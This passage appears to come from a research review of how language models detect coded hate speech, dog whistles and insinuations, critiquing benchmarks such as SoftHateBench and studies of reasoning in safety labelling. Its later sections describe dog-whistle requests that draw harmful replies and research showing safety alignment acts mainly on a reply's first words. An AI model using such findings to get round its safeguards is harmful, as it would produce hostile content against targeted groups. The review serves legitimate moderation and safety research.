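Many codes are too rare for a model to learn from repetition. Of the 184 coded expressions that Wan and colleagues identified, 111 appeared only once, while the most common appeared 102 times. The real share of codes that appear only once is probably higher, because Wan and colleagues searched for coded reviews with a growing dictionary and would have missed many expressions outside it. They also note that a code's meaning becomes less hidden as the code becomes popular. The codes a model knows best are therefore likely to be the ones that need the least decoding.

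Existing codes can acquire new meanings too. The glossary that Kruk and colleagues used lists "terrorist" as a dog whistle about Muslims, but they found Reddit users applying it to liberals who support LGBTQ rights. A model that had memorised the glossary would recognise the word but misidentify its target.

### Does outside knowledge help?

Retrieval means finding relevant information outside the model and adding it to the prompt. It can be very effective when the problem is a single unfamiliar term. Llama-3.3 correctly defined 90.3% of the Incels terms, about twice as many as without context, when the prompt included ten forum posts containing the term and fuller instructions that named the forum and its ideology. The posts did not state the definitions, so the model had to infer them from how people used the terms. On the easier task of recognising slang, most models found more of the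 in-group terms when given example posts but also mistook more ordinary words for slang.

Wan and colleagues had models predict the star rating of each coded review, first from the original text and then from a version with the codes replaced by their meanings. Replacing the codes reduced the average squared error from 1.90 to 1.27 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.30 to 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.55 for GPT-5-mini. It made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the two best detectors, possibly because they already understood most of the codes.

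The benefit was small in an experiment on hate speech itself. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash write neutral background for every post in *Latent Hatred*, hateful or not. They did not tell Gemini that the task concerned hate speech. A small classifier then learned to label the posts with different kinds of added context:

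| Added context | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia text about people, places and organisations in the post | 0.70 |
| ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts | 0.74 |
| Background written by Gemini, best method of adding it | 0.75 |
| Background written by Gemini, other methods | 0.71 to 0.73 |

Wikipedia text made the classifier slightly worse. An encyclopedia is a poor source for this purpose because it mostly gives the public meaning of a name, and many dog whistles, such as "dual citizens", are not names. The background Gemini supplied was more useful, but it came from the model's memory, so it could not explain codes newer than Gemini's training data. The small classifier may also have used the background poorly, and a large model might gain more from the same text.

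Another approach is to tell a model how codes work in general. *Beyond Surface Forms* added a list of encoding mechanisms to the prompts of three models and tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The models did better with this list than with any of four earlier lists or with none. The same list, unchanged, also gave the best results on 800 Chinese reviews. Wei and colleagues found that describing their six rhetorical devices consistently improved the detection of implicit hate in Chinese and English. Such descriptions should go out of date more slowly than a glossary. However, part of the gain may come just from alerting the model that a text could be coded.

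None of these experiments had a large model look up a newly coined dog whistle and then judge the post that contained it. That would be the most direct test of whether retrieval can keep moderation up to date.

### The argument model behind SoftHateBench

Retrieval cannot supply a conclusion that the writer leaves the reader to draw. To write texts that depend on such conclusions, Su and colleagues used the Argumentum Model of Topics, a theory of how arguments persuade. It divides an argument into visible and hidden parts:

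| Part | Example | Visible in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | Groups that increase crime harm the community. | Yes |
| Claim about the group | This group increases crime in our town. | Yes |
| Premise | This group harms our community. | No |
| Rule | If something causes harm, it should be controlled. | No |
| Conclusion | This group should be expelled. | No |

The reader first combines the shared value with the claim to reach the premise, then applies the rule to the premise to reach the conclusion. Neither step has to be strictly valid for the argument to work, as long as the reader finds each one natural enough not to question it. In this example, the rule supports controlling the group, which is much less than expelling it.

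Su and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to build their texts backward from a hostile conclusion. The model wrote a premise that would support the conclusion, then split that premise into the two visible claims.

### What happened when models received the premise

Su and colleagues tested whether models miss soft hate speech because they cannot recognise hostility or because they cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind it. They gave Gemma3-4B, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B the text alone, with its premise, or with both the premise and the rule. Detection rates rose at each step for all three models, and the gains were largest on insinuations. Qwen3-4B caught 23.0% of the insinuations from the text alone, 92.4% with the premise, and 94.2% with both the premise and the rule.

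Su and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because they miss inferential steps, not because they cannot recognise hate speech. The experiment does not establish this, because the premise can itself be openly hostile. "This group harms our community" is already an accusation, and it names the group, which the insinuations deliberately avoid. A model could ignore the original post, judge only the premise and still score highly. With the premise, Qwen3-4B caught 92.4% of insinuations, close to the 93.5% of hard posts it had caught. We would expect this if the premise had made the hostility explicit.

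The human checks on the dataset support this interpretation. Annotators found only 64.0% of the insinuations valid. If that rate holds across the whole set, about 360 of every 1,000 are invalid. Qwen3-4B flagged 924 of every 1,000 when it had the premise, so it must have flagged at least 284 of the invalid ones, or 79%. Annotators found no hostile opinion in such texts, so the model was probably reacting to the premise.

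The small gain from adding the rule is weak evidence about whether models lack the rule, because Qwen3-4B had only 7.6 points left to gain when it was added. Supplying the rule without the premise would be more informative. The rule "If something causes harm, it should be controlled" contains no accusation against anyone, so a model would still have to connect it to the text.

The experiment does provide evidence against another explanation, that Qwen3-4B understood the insinuations but treated the opinions behind them as acceptable. In that case, it should have continued to answer "safe" when it was given the premise, and it rarely did. The model may still have inferred the premise from the text alone but not counted it, because the writer had never stated it and the instructions did not mention implied meaning.

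### The missing controls

A better test would also add premises to harmless texts. Su and colleagues had 500 harmless items made by the same method, but they report no premise test on them. Adding each item's own friendly premise, such as that a group benefits the community, would show whether extra text alone makes a model flag more items. But this would not be enough, because a friendly premise reveals the right answer just as a hostile one does.

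In the harder version of the test, the model would see harmless texts paired with hostile premises and have to judge whether each text supports its premise. A model that follows the reasoning should usually answer no. If it also flagged most of these harmless texts, its success on the insinuations would be weak evidence that it can draw inferences.

Kruk and colleagues' dog whistle test includes a control of this kind. GPT-4 received the same coded meaning for hostile and innocent uses of a term, so it could not use the definition alone to tell them apart. Brook and Markov also added background to both hateful and harmless posts, and their best result was only three points higher than without it. Their dataset, classifier and measure differ from those of Su and colleagues, so the gains are not directly comparable. Even so, such a small gain makes it doubtful that neutral context would produce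 anything like Qwen3-4B's 69-point rise.

The other missing control is to have the tested model write the premise itself. A moderator receives only the post, so a model that needs someone else to supply the premise has not solved the problem. If Qwen3-4B wrote accurate premises and then caught most of the insinuations, it would have the necessary ability but fail to use it when asked for a one-word verdict. If its premises missed the accusation, the inference itself would be the problem. This test would also need harmless posts, because a model looking for a hidden accusation may invent one.

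### Matching the remedy to the post

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compare remedies for the two problems on the same datasets in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*. They separate posts that require knowledge of a hidden target from posts that require inferring missing context. For the knowledge posts, a large model writes a neutral explanation, and a small classifier reads it together with the post. For the inference posts, the large model judges the post itself, using a written guide it revised by working through ten labelled examples. The table shows the accuracy of each remedy on both kinds of post.

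| Dataset | Knowledge posts: explanation | Knowledge posts: guided inference | Inference posts: explanation | Inference posts: guided inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (English) | 84.5% | 81.6% | 71.3% | 80.9% |
| *Latent Hatred* (English) | 81.2% | 72.5% | 63.9% | 68.1% |
| State ToxiCN (Chinese) | 74.9% | 72.6% | 61.8% | 69.5% |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 93.4% | 71.7% | 90.8% | 91.0% |

The intended remedy did better in all eight comparisons, though by only 0.2 points for the inference posts in ProsCons. This fits the idea that the two problems need different solutions. But the remedies also differ in which model makes the final decision and in how that model learns the task, so the results do not separate the effect of knowledge from that of inference. The large models, GPT-4 for English and DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese, wrote the explanations without looking anything up, so when an explanation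 was correct, the large model already had the knowledge and only the small classifier lacked it.

Some posts require both knowledge and inference. Wang and colleagues place "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in" among the posts that need knowledge. A reader needs to know a common stereotype to guess who "they" are, but also has to infer that the writer is blaming them for the crime.

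## Does reasoning before the label help?

Reasoning before the label has mixed effects. In paired tests on general safety labelling, most models became slightly more accurate with reasoning switched on. But when researchers allowed very few false alarms, every model caught fewer unsafe texts with reasoning on. Structured questions have given better results than free reasoning, although the studies that used them changed several things at once. Little of this evidence covers coded hate speech separately, so most of it applies only indirectly.

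### What a written step could do

A model produces each word from the text so far, including its own output. If it first writes out whom a post is about and what the writer wants readers to conclude, it bases its label on that explanation as well as the post. In the headscarf insinuation, for example, it could write that "certain religious garments" means Muslim women's headscarves and that the writer approves of banning them. The hostility would then be explicit before the model labeled the post. Small models caught far more insinuations when researchers supplied the premise, so a model that wrote accurate premises for itself might improve too.

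But reasoning can also lead a model to a coded post's innocent meaning, and extra steps help little if none of them supplies the hidden one. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of posts that combine text and images, describes a joke about too much soap in a dishwasher, in which the dishwasher stands for a woman. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o interpreted the joke as a complaint about an appliance, and it labelled the post harmless. The study's own system, which divides the decision among roles such as prosecutor and judge, also missed the hidden meaning.

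Reasoning could also make a model apply its instructions too literally. It might check an insinuation against each rule in turn and find no violation, as a literal reader of the headscarf argument would.

A model may write reasons for a label it has already chosen. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* reports that a GPT model asked to explain why comments were toxic tended to give generic, template-like answers. Such explanations would fit almost any comment, so they reveal little about how a model chose its label.

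### GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma3-4B

On SoftHateBench, GPT-OSS-20B, which often reasons before it answers, caught 10.7% of the insinuations. Gemma3-4B, a model about a fifth its size, caught 42.0%. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that generic chain of thought is not enough to detect soft hate speech, which is a fair reading. But the comparison does not show that reasoning made GPT-OSS worse, because the two models come from different companies and differ in size, training and how readily they flag text.

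A model's readiness to flag text could matter a great deal here. Gemma3-4B leaned toward the "offensive" label in the persona study, and its small size may be part of the reason. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* compared eleven models on benign comments and found that, among both open and proprietary models, smaller ones tended to raise more false alarms than larger ones. Su and colleagues did not run Gemma on their harmless texts, so its false-positive rate on them is unknown.

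A rough calculation shows how much the threshold could explain. GPT-OSS flagged about 11% of the insinuations and 0.5% of the harmless texts. Suppose its scores for both kinds of text follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold low enough to flag 5% of the harmless texts would then catch about 38% of the insinuations, close to Gemma's 42.0%. The estimate depends on only two or three false alarms, so the true figure could be from about 20% to 65%.

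Other results from the same test do not suggest that reasoning has a consistent effect. ShieldGemma-2B, a guard model that answers directly, also caught 10.7% of the insinuations. GPT-5-mini, which belongs to a family of reasoning models, caught the most, although Su and colleagues do not report how much it reasoned.

GPT-OSS did better than DeepSeek-V3.1 on arguments and coded names but much worse on insinuations, which usually include a denial of ill will. Perhaps GPT-OSS treated those denials as sincere in its reasoning. Researchers could check this by reading the reasoning, and could measure the effect of reasoning by running GPT-OSS at different reasoning levels on the same hateful and harmless texts.

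### The same model with reasoning on and off

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of paired comparison for general safety labelling. The models labelled requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies as safe or unsafe, using nine test sets. They did this both with reasoning on, writing their reasons before the label, and with reasoning off, giving the label immediately. For models that reason by default, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block to make them skip that step.

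Chegini and colleagues measured accuracy at each model's normal threshold. They also used the probability that each model assigned to "unsafe" as a score, and raised the threshold until the model flagged no more than a chosen share of the safe texts. The table shows average results, in percent, with reasoning on and off.

| Model | Accuracy (on / off) | Detection rate at 1% false positives (on / off) | Detection rate at 5% false positives (on / off) |
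|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8 / 54.5 | 3.5 / 21.7 | 20.9 / 41.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7 / 80.0 | 29.5 / 31.8 | 55.1 / 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 / 78.6 | 21.7 / 33.5 | 52.8 / 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9 / 79.4 | 30.4 / 32.6 | 59.7 / 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 / 80.5 | 24.1 / 36.1 | 57.8 / 62.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 31.7 | 40.2 / 59.1 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 / 81.7 | 16.1 / 39.8 | 49.6 / 62.9 |
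| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 80.2 / 81.9 | 22.3 / 39.9 | 54.9 / 63.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for safety labelling | 80.6 / 76.9 | 13.8 / 40.0 | 46.0 / 62.6 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in seven of the nine cases but lowered the detection rate in every case at both limits. Suppose a large platform uses the fine-tuned Llama model to check a million posts, of which 10,000 are harmful, and lets it wrongly flag 1% of the harmless posts, or 9,900. At the measured rates, the model would catch about 4,000 harmful posts without reasoning and 1,380 with it.

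Reasoning can raise a model's accuracy while lowering detection because it moves the point at which the model flags a text. Llama-3-1B gained 11 points of accuracy with reasoning because its normal threshold, which had worked badly without it, worked better. But the chance that the model scored a random unsafe text higher than a random safe one fell from 80% to 73%. Even when Chegini and colleagues allowed 15% false positives, reasoning did not raise the average detection rate of any of the five Llama and Qwen2.5 models they tested without fine-tuning.

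The results for Llama-3-8B suggest that reasoning can make a model more lenient. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and added 63 new ones, leaving 453. Chegini and colleagues present this as an example of reasoning improving accuracy, but their averages for the untuned model show accuracy falling from 80.0% to 77.7% with reasoning. If both results cover the same model and texts, reasoning must have caused more missed unsafe texts than it prevented false alarms. That would make the model less useful to a moderator trying to catch insinuations.

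### Confident mistakes

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of detection to overconfidence. After reasoning, models gave most texts a probability close to 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. A strict threshold only works if harmless texts that look suspicious score lower than harmful ones, and reasoning removed much of that difference.

To watch this happen, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each word fragment and asked for the label. In one case, the probability that the model assigned to a safe text being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability also rose steadily. But this average includes only texts that the model ended up flagging, so it does not show that reasoning generally pushes models toward "unsafe". For texts that the model wrongly passed, the probability would presumably have ended low.

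Two remedies helped somewhat. Averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning usually brought detection at 1% false positives close to the level without reasoning, and slightly above it for three of the five models in the main comparison. When reasoning was on, telling a model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to chatbots, this instruction raised QwQ-32B's detection rate at 1% false positives from 21.5% to 40.1%. Models still did better overall without reasoning.

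Reasoning helped more in the study's other task, deciding whether an answer agreed with a source document. On financial documents, it raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%. On questions about COVID-19, it raised the same model's detection rate at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%. Detecting soft hate speech may be more like this task than like ordinary safety labelling, because the reader has to combine several claims. However, the text of an insinuation doesn't confirm what its writer meant, so a model can't check its interpretation the way it can check a financial answer against the document. A paired test on soft hate speech is needed to show which task it resembles more.

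### Guard models that reason

Some developers now train guard models to reason. GuardReasoner, from 2025, was trained on safety labels accompanied by written reasoning. Chegini and colleagues note that it achieved strong F1 scores but that its developers did not examine its performance at very low false-positive rates. The fine-tuned Llama model in the table is a separate model trained on GuardReasoner's data, about 128,000 examples, so its results give some idea of performance at those rates.

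With reasoning on and its normal threshold, the fine-tuned model caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. Under the 1% limit, it caught only 13.8%, about half as many as before fine-tuning. With reasoning off, fine-tuning instead raised detection under that limit from 31.8% to 40.0%. Training on examples with written reasoning may therefore help a model even if it later answers directly. But the training also included labels, so the reasoning may not have caused the gain.

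OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, takes a policy written by the operator and reasons about whether a text breaks it. SoftHateBench's prompt lacked a rule about implied conclusions, but an operator could add one to the policy without retraining the model.

### Checklists and other structured reasoning

A checklist specifies the questions a model must answer, which free reasoning leaves open. In the antisemitism study by Patel and colleagues, guided steps improved results more reliably than a plain request to think step by step.

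Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, divide the decision into ten yes-or-no questions. Several of them suit soft hate speech:

- Does the text target a protected group, explicitly or implicitly?
- Does it blame the group for social problems?
- Does it support discrimination or exclusion?
- Does the writer endorse the hostile message, or only quote or criticise it?
- Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

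The model answers each of the ten questions with a short justification, without access to its other answers. A decision tree, a simple set of branching rules learned from labelled posts, then uses the ten answers to decide whether the text is hate speech, so the model never has to.

Girón and colleagues compared this checklist method with a direct question, using eight open-weight models and five datasets. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The checklist did better in 37 of 40 comparisons. Gemma3-4B improved from 0.62 to 0.81 on HateXplain, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.82 to 0.92 on posts from Stormfront. Two of the three losses came from the smallest model, Llama 3 1B.

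Because AUC does not depend on a threshold, these gains cannot come simply from flagging more texts. But they do not show how many more hateful texts a platform would catch at a given false-positive rate. The decision tree may work poorly when that rate must be very low. Each of its final branches must cover at least 1% of the training posts, so it can give at most 100 different scores, and moving the threshold by one step may add many false positives.

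It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from breaking up the question. The checklist prompts included explanations and worked examples, and the decision tree learned from labelled posts in other datasets, while the direct prompt had none of this help. A fairer comparison would give the direct prompt the same examples and fit a threshold to the same labelled posts.

The checklist is also slow. Gemma3-27B took 2.7 seconds per text on a single graphics card, so a platform might use the method only on doubtful posts. Wang and colleagues similarly set aside implicit hate whose meaning has become public knowledge, which they consider simple enough for a small classifier.

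*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) tested another structure, a system of several cooperating model agents, on implicit hate. The system caught 75% of the hateful texts on average, compared with 42% to 59% for three prompting methods. F1 also rose, which suggests that the system did not catch more hate just by flagging everything. It still missed stereotypes that require wider social and political knowledge to recognize. The system changed both how the models reasoned and how many times they processed each text, so extra computation could explain part of the gain.

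### Training on explanations

Developers can also train models on explanations. *SMARTER* (2025) describes a method that starts with a few labelled examples. A model writes explanations for them and learns to prefer some of its responses to others. One model then trains on another's responses. The study reports that the resulting toxicity detectors outperformed several commercial models. Because the training teaches labels and explanations together, this result does not show how much the explanations helped.

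Explanations written by a safety-aligned model may leave out what a detector needs to learn. Kath and colleagues describe research by Meguellati (2025) that added model-written explanations to training examples. The detectors performed about as well as those trained with human-written explanations, but only when the models writing the explanations were carefully prompted. Otherwise, the models often cleaned up or censored the toxic language they were supposed to explain.

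Scoring explanations can create the same problem. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score replies and often supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Four language models explained each of 30,899 posts three times. The first explanation used only the post, the second also used a human judgment of whether the post was offensive, and the third added the target group and stereotype that people had identified.

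One post compared dark humour to a job because "not everyone gets it". A good explanation has to mention the stereotype that links certain racial groups with unemployment, but general-purpose reward models tended to give lower scores to explanations that included this kind of information. Vecchi and colleagues attribute this to safety training that penalises any mention of offensive ideas. A moderator trained with such a reward model could learn to leave out the stereotype.

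Vecchi and colleagues built a replacement that keeps the separate qualities an existing reward model measures, such as helpfulness and safety, but learns new weights for them. It learns from pairs of explanations, using this formula:

probability that explanation A is better than B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. For offensive posts, the preferred explanation in training is the one written with more human information.

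The new model ranked explanations better than general reward models did, but the test favours it because the test and the model's training both rest on the assumption that more human information produces a better explanation. Human readers agreed with it on average, though not consistently. The study tested only the ranking of explanations, so it does not show that a moderator trained with this reward would detect more hate.

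### Do the written reasons drive the label?

A model can give the right label for the wrong reason. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* describes a post that GPT-4o correctly labelled as religious hate. The model explained that the post associated Muslims with camels in a possibly demeaning way, but it missed the more specific sexual insult behind the joke. A test that counts only labels would mark this answer correct, although the model might easily miss a similar joke with a less obvious connection to religion.

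*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) tests whether the words quoted in an explanation affect the model's verdict. It hides those words from the model and measures how much the model's estimated probability of hate changes. The score is high if the change is large for a text the model had called hateful, or small for one it had called harmless.

On *Latent Hatred*, GPT-4o scored 0.68 out of 1 on this measure, Qwen-7B 0.57, Gemma-27B 0.44 and Mistral-7B 0.22. All seven models tested stated a clear conclusion every time, so a confident explanation did not indicate that the quoted words mattered. GPT-4o scored higher (0.81) on HateCheck, where most sentences are blunt. This may be because openly hateful sentences contain words that explain the verdict by themselves, while coded posts often do not.

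This measure has serious limits for soft hate speech. A model that takes an insinuation literally and calls it harmless may get a high score for its mistaken explanation, because hiding the quoted words changes nothing. It may get a low score when it correctly infers hostility from a whole argument, since hiding one phrase changes little. The test also covers only the quoted words, not the reasoning that connects them to the verdict.

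Hu and Lee had three annotators review 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. The annotators agreed with the automatic scores for quoted words and target groups about as closely as they agreed with one another. When a model's verdict conflicted with the dataset's label, annotators sided with the model 74.8% of the time if its explanation had an overall score above 0.5, and with the dataset 77.3% of the time if the score was 0.5 or lower.

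Some apparent model errors are probably labelling errors. For example, *Latent Hatred* labels the post "hate white people" as not hateful. But the annotators could read the model's explanation before deciding, so a persuasive explanation may have influenced them.

A more direct test changes the reasoning and keeps the post the same. Chegini and colleagues came close to this by interrupting models partway through their reasoning. A model's rating of the same text could go from probably safe to almost certainly unsafe as it wrote more, which suggests that the written reasoning can affect the label and is not always a justification for a decision already made. For coded hate speech, researchers could edit the reasoning to replace an accurate statement of the post's hidden conclusion with an innocent one, then see whether the label changes. They would also need to make the reverse change for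 harmless posts, the kind of control that the supplied-premise experiment lacked.

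## Why does safety training carry over poorly from slurs to insinuation?

Nobody has yet shown why safety training helps so little with insinuation, but three explanations are plausible. Most hostile examples in training may be overt, so models learn to react to offensive words and group names. Safety training may change how a model replies more than what it recognises. Or models may fail to flag politely worded hostility because developers also train them not to censor political argument.

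The evidence for surface cues is the most direct because it comes from tests of hate speech detection, although most sentences in those tests are blunt. The evidence about replies and recognition comes from studies of what models write, so applying it to detection is an inference. The political explanation rests on only a few suggestive results.

### Swearwords as a cue

Su and colleagues favour the explanation that alignment mainly curbs overt toxicity and keyword matches, and does not make a model reliable at detecting hostile reasoning. Their results show that models miss coded hate speech but not why, because the study did not compare aligned models with unaligned versions of the same models.

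A model that relies on surface cues should change its verdict when someone adds or removes an offensive word, even if the meaning stays the same. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, tested this with sentences from HateCheck. They used four general open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the guard model Llama Guard 3, and Google's Perspective API. They changed the sentences in three ways:

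- When they blanked out a swearword, every system caught fewer of the hateful sentences. The systems also stopped flagging many of the harmless ones.
- When they replaced the swearword with a tag saying that a profanity had stood there, detection fell much less, and for some models it rose slightly.
- When they added a swearword to a sentence that had none, the systems wrongly flagged many more harmless sentences. On hateful sentences, the addition made little difference to the language models.

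The false alarms are good evidence that models treat swearing as a sign of hate. A complaint about a late train is not hateful just because the writer swears. Larger models made this mistake more often than smaller ones within the narrow range of sizes tested.

The misses are harder to interpret because some of the blanked-out words were probably slurs, and a sentence may no longer be hateful without its slur. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that blanking out a word can change the correct label.

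The result most relevant to coded hate speech is that adding a swearword to hateful sentences without profanity hardly helped models detect them. This suggests that the models didn't need profanity to notice hate. However, they may have had little room to improve, because HateCheck's sentences are blunt and small models already caught most of the hateful ones in Dragomir's tests.

Llama Guard 3 was the least affected by added or missing swearwords, which Ye and colleagues attribute to its safety training. Yet a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 detected almost none of the insinuations in SoftHateBench. If the two versions behave alike, reliance on swearwords cannot be the main reason that guard models miss insinuation.

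Ye and colleagues also tested the general models on REACT, a dataset in several languages. A few labelled examples made most models substantially more accurate on hateful sentences, with and without profanity, but made several models worse on harmless swearing. Evidently, a few examples can help a model catch more hate without teaching it to ignore swearwords.

### The same sentence about different groups

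A group's name can also act as a cue. Wang and Song (2026) tested this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* with 421 HateCheck sentence templates (325 hateful, 96 harmless), changing only the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants.

They tested four models from developers based in China: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. On the whole of HateCheck, all four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. Wang and Song then calculated how much more often each model missed hate against one group than the same sentences about the others:

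excess miss rate for women = miss rate for women − average miss rate for the other six groups

They repeated the test after adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The table shows the excess miss rates in percentage points.

| Model and group | Without the definition | With the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 |
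| GLM, women | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 |

The definition did not close the gap for women, and the small improvements could be due to chance. It made Hy4 worse on immigrants. HateCheck counts immigrants as a protected group, but its definition does not name them. Hy4 passed some sentences that it had previously flagged, and its explanations cited this omission.

Hy4 passed "Women are just so sickening" but flagged the same sentence about any other group. Because only the group's name changed, the name must have affected the verdict. The models' reasons also changed with the group. In 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed hate against women, it described the hostility as personal or not aimed at a group, but cited protected status when it flagged the same sentence about another group. DeepSeek did this in 9 of 16 templates.

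These explanations are a problem for the simplest version of the surface-cue account. Hy4 often described the text as expressing "strong personal dislike" of women, so it had detected the hostility. It seems to have applied a narrower definition of hate speech to women than to other groups. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its label, but here the reasons changed along with the label.

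Other errors fit the surface-cue account better. All four models wrongly flagged or passed the same 26 sentences, about ten times as many as Wang and Song would expect if the models erred independently. Of these, 24 were personal abuse or attacks on people outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these as non-hateful, but all four models flagged them as hate speech. GLM also wrongly flagged 13 sentences about Black people, 8 of which used slurs that members of the group have reclaimed. In both cases the models seem to have reacted to abusive words rather than to an attack on a group.

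SoftHateBench offers a similar comparison for soft hate speech, which the audit does not include. When Su and colleagues replaced a group's name with a vaguer expression, detection fell by 17 to 24 points in all six general models. The share of items in which human readers could infer a hostile opinion fell by only 9 points, so the models probably depended on the name more than the readers did. However, one guard model, Qwen3Guard-4B, became much more likely to flag the text.

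### Dog whistles in requests

If safety training mostly teaches models to react to offensive words, models should also be less careful with a request that contains a dog whistle instead of a slur. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models replied to such requests in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*. They wrote 50 request templates, such as one asking how the model would join an online discussion of a given term. They filled these with dog whistles to make 11,150 requests, and with openly offensive terms to make 5,900 more.

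Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated 16.70% of the replies to dog whistles as harmful, compared with 3.83% of those to offensive terms. All ten models, including the proprietary GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse with dog whistles. Human reviewers agreed with Claude on 92.6% of a sample of 500 replies.

The fourfold difference is probably overstated, because Claude judged the two sets by different standards. It could mark a reply to a dog whistle as harmful because of the reply's hidden meaning, but it counted only open hostility in replies to offensive terms. Openly hostile replies to dog whistles were rare, so the difference might have shrunk a great deal or even disappeared if Claude had counted only open hostility in both sets.

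A harmful rating also does not show whether the model detected a term's coded meaning. A model might praise the term in its literal sense, and the judge could still rate the reply as an endorsement of the coded meaning. Requests worded in favour of the term produced harmful replies 21.25% of the time, compared with 13.50% for requests worded against it. This difference could arise whether or not the model detected the coded meaning.

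Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may understand dog whistles better and then go along with them. Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful replies to 19.75% of the dog-whistle requests, compared with 16.78% for the 8B version. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models was also worse, by 0.9 percentage points. These differences are small and have other possible causes. But if the suggestion is right, the larger models recognised the hostility and their safety training still failed to change the reply. A lack of surface cues would only partly explain that failure.

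A low rate of harmful replies does not show that a model can detect coded hate speech. GPT-OSS-20B had the second-lowest rate of harmful replies to dog whistles, at 12.69%, but missed most of the insinuations in SoftHateBench.

### What the training examples contain

The surface-cue account also assumes that most hostile training examples are overt. Models fine-tuned on *ParsHate*'s mostly explicit examples did badly on implicit hate, which is the clearest evidence that this matters. Those models were trained to detect hate rather than to reply safely, so the result shows that overt examples can leave a model weak on implicit hate but doesn't establish that this happened in safety training.

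Safety-trained models respond to more than slurs. Su and colleagues report that asking a model directly for soft hate speech works poorly, partly because the model's alignment suppresses hostile reasoning. The requested post would contain no slur and would hide its hostile aim, but the request states that aim.

### Safety training and the first words of a reply

Safety training may also change how a model responds to harmful content without much improving its ability to judge what is harmful. In that case, a model could detect the hostility in an insinuation and still label it "safe".

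Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training can work mainly by changing the start of a reply. They used 330 harmful requests to compare safety-aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which had only been pretrained. The aligned Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

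The researchers then started the base models' replies with a short refusal and let the models continue. This made the base models almost as safe as the aligned ones:

| Model | Harmful replies, no refusal supplied | Harmful replies, refusal supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, aligned | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% |
| Gemma-7B, aligned | 2.1% | 0% |

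The ranges cover five different refusal openings. The base models had learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making the models likely to open with a refusal.

To check whether the aligned models had changed in this way, Qi and colleagues measured how far their next-word probabilities differed from those of the base models at each position in a harmful reply:

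difference = sum over all possible next word fragments of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the aligned model assigns to a fragment, and q is the probability that the base model assigns to it. The result is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. It was much higher for the first few fragments than for later ones, so most of the change from safety training was at the start.

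Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because people who write example replies almost never begin with harmful content and then refuse. They also point to reinforcement learning, where a model that always refuses at once rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it rarely gets a low reward for continuing one.

Alignment is "shallow" here in the sense that safety training has its largest effect at the start of a reply, not in the sense that the model reads a post superficially. A moderation verdict is often a single word, so it falls where that effect is largest. But the aligned models had learned to open with a refusal when a user made a harmful request, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they had also learned to answer "hateful" when shown a hostile post. The finding matters for detection only because it shows that a model can become much safer without necessarily becoming better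 at recognising harm.

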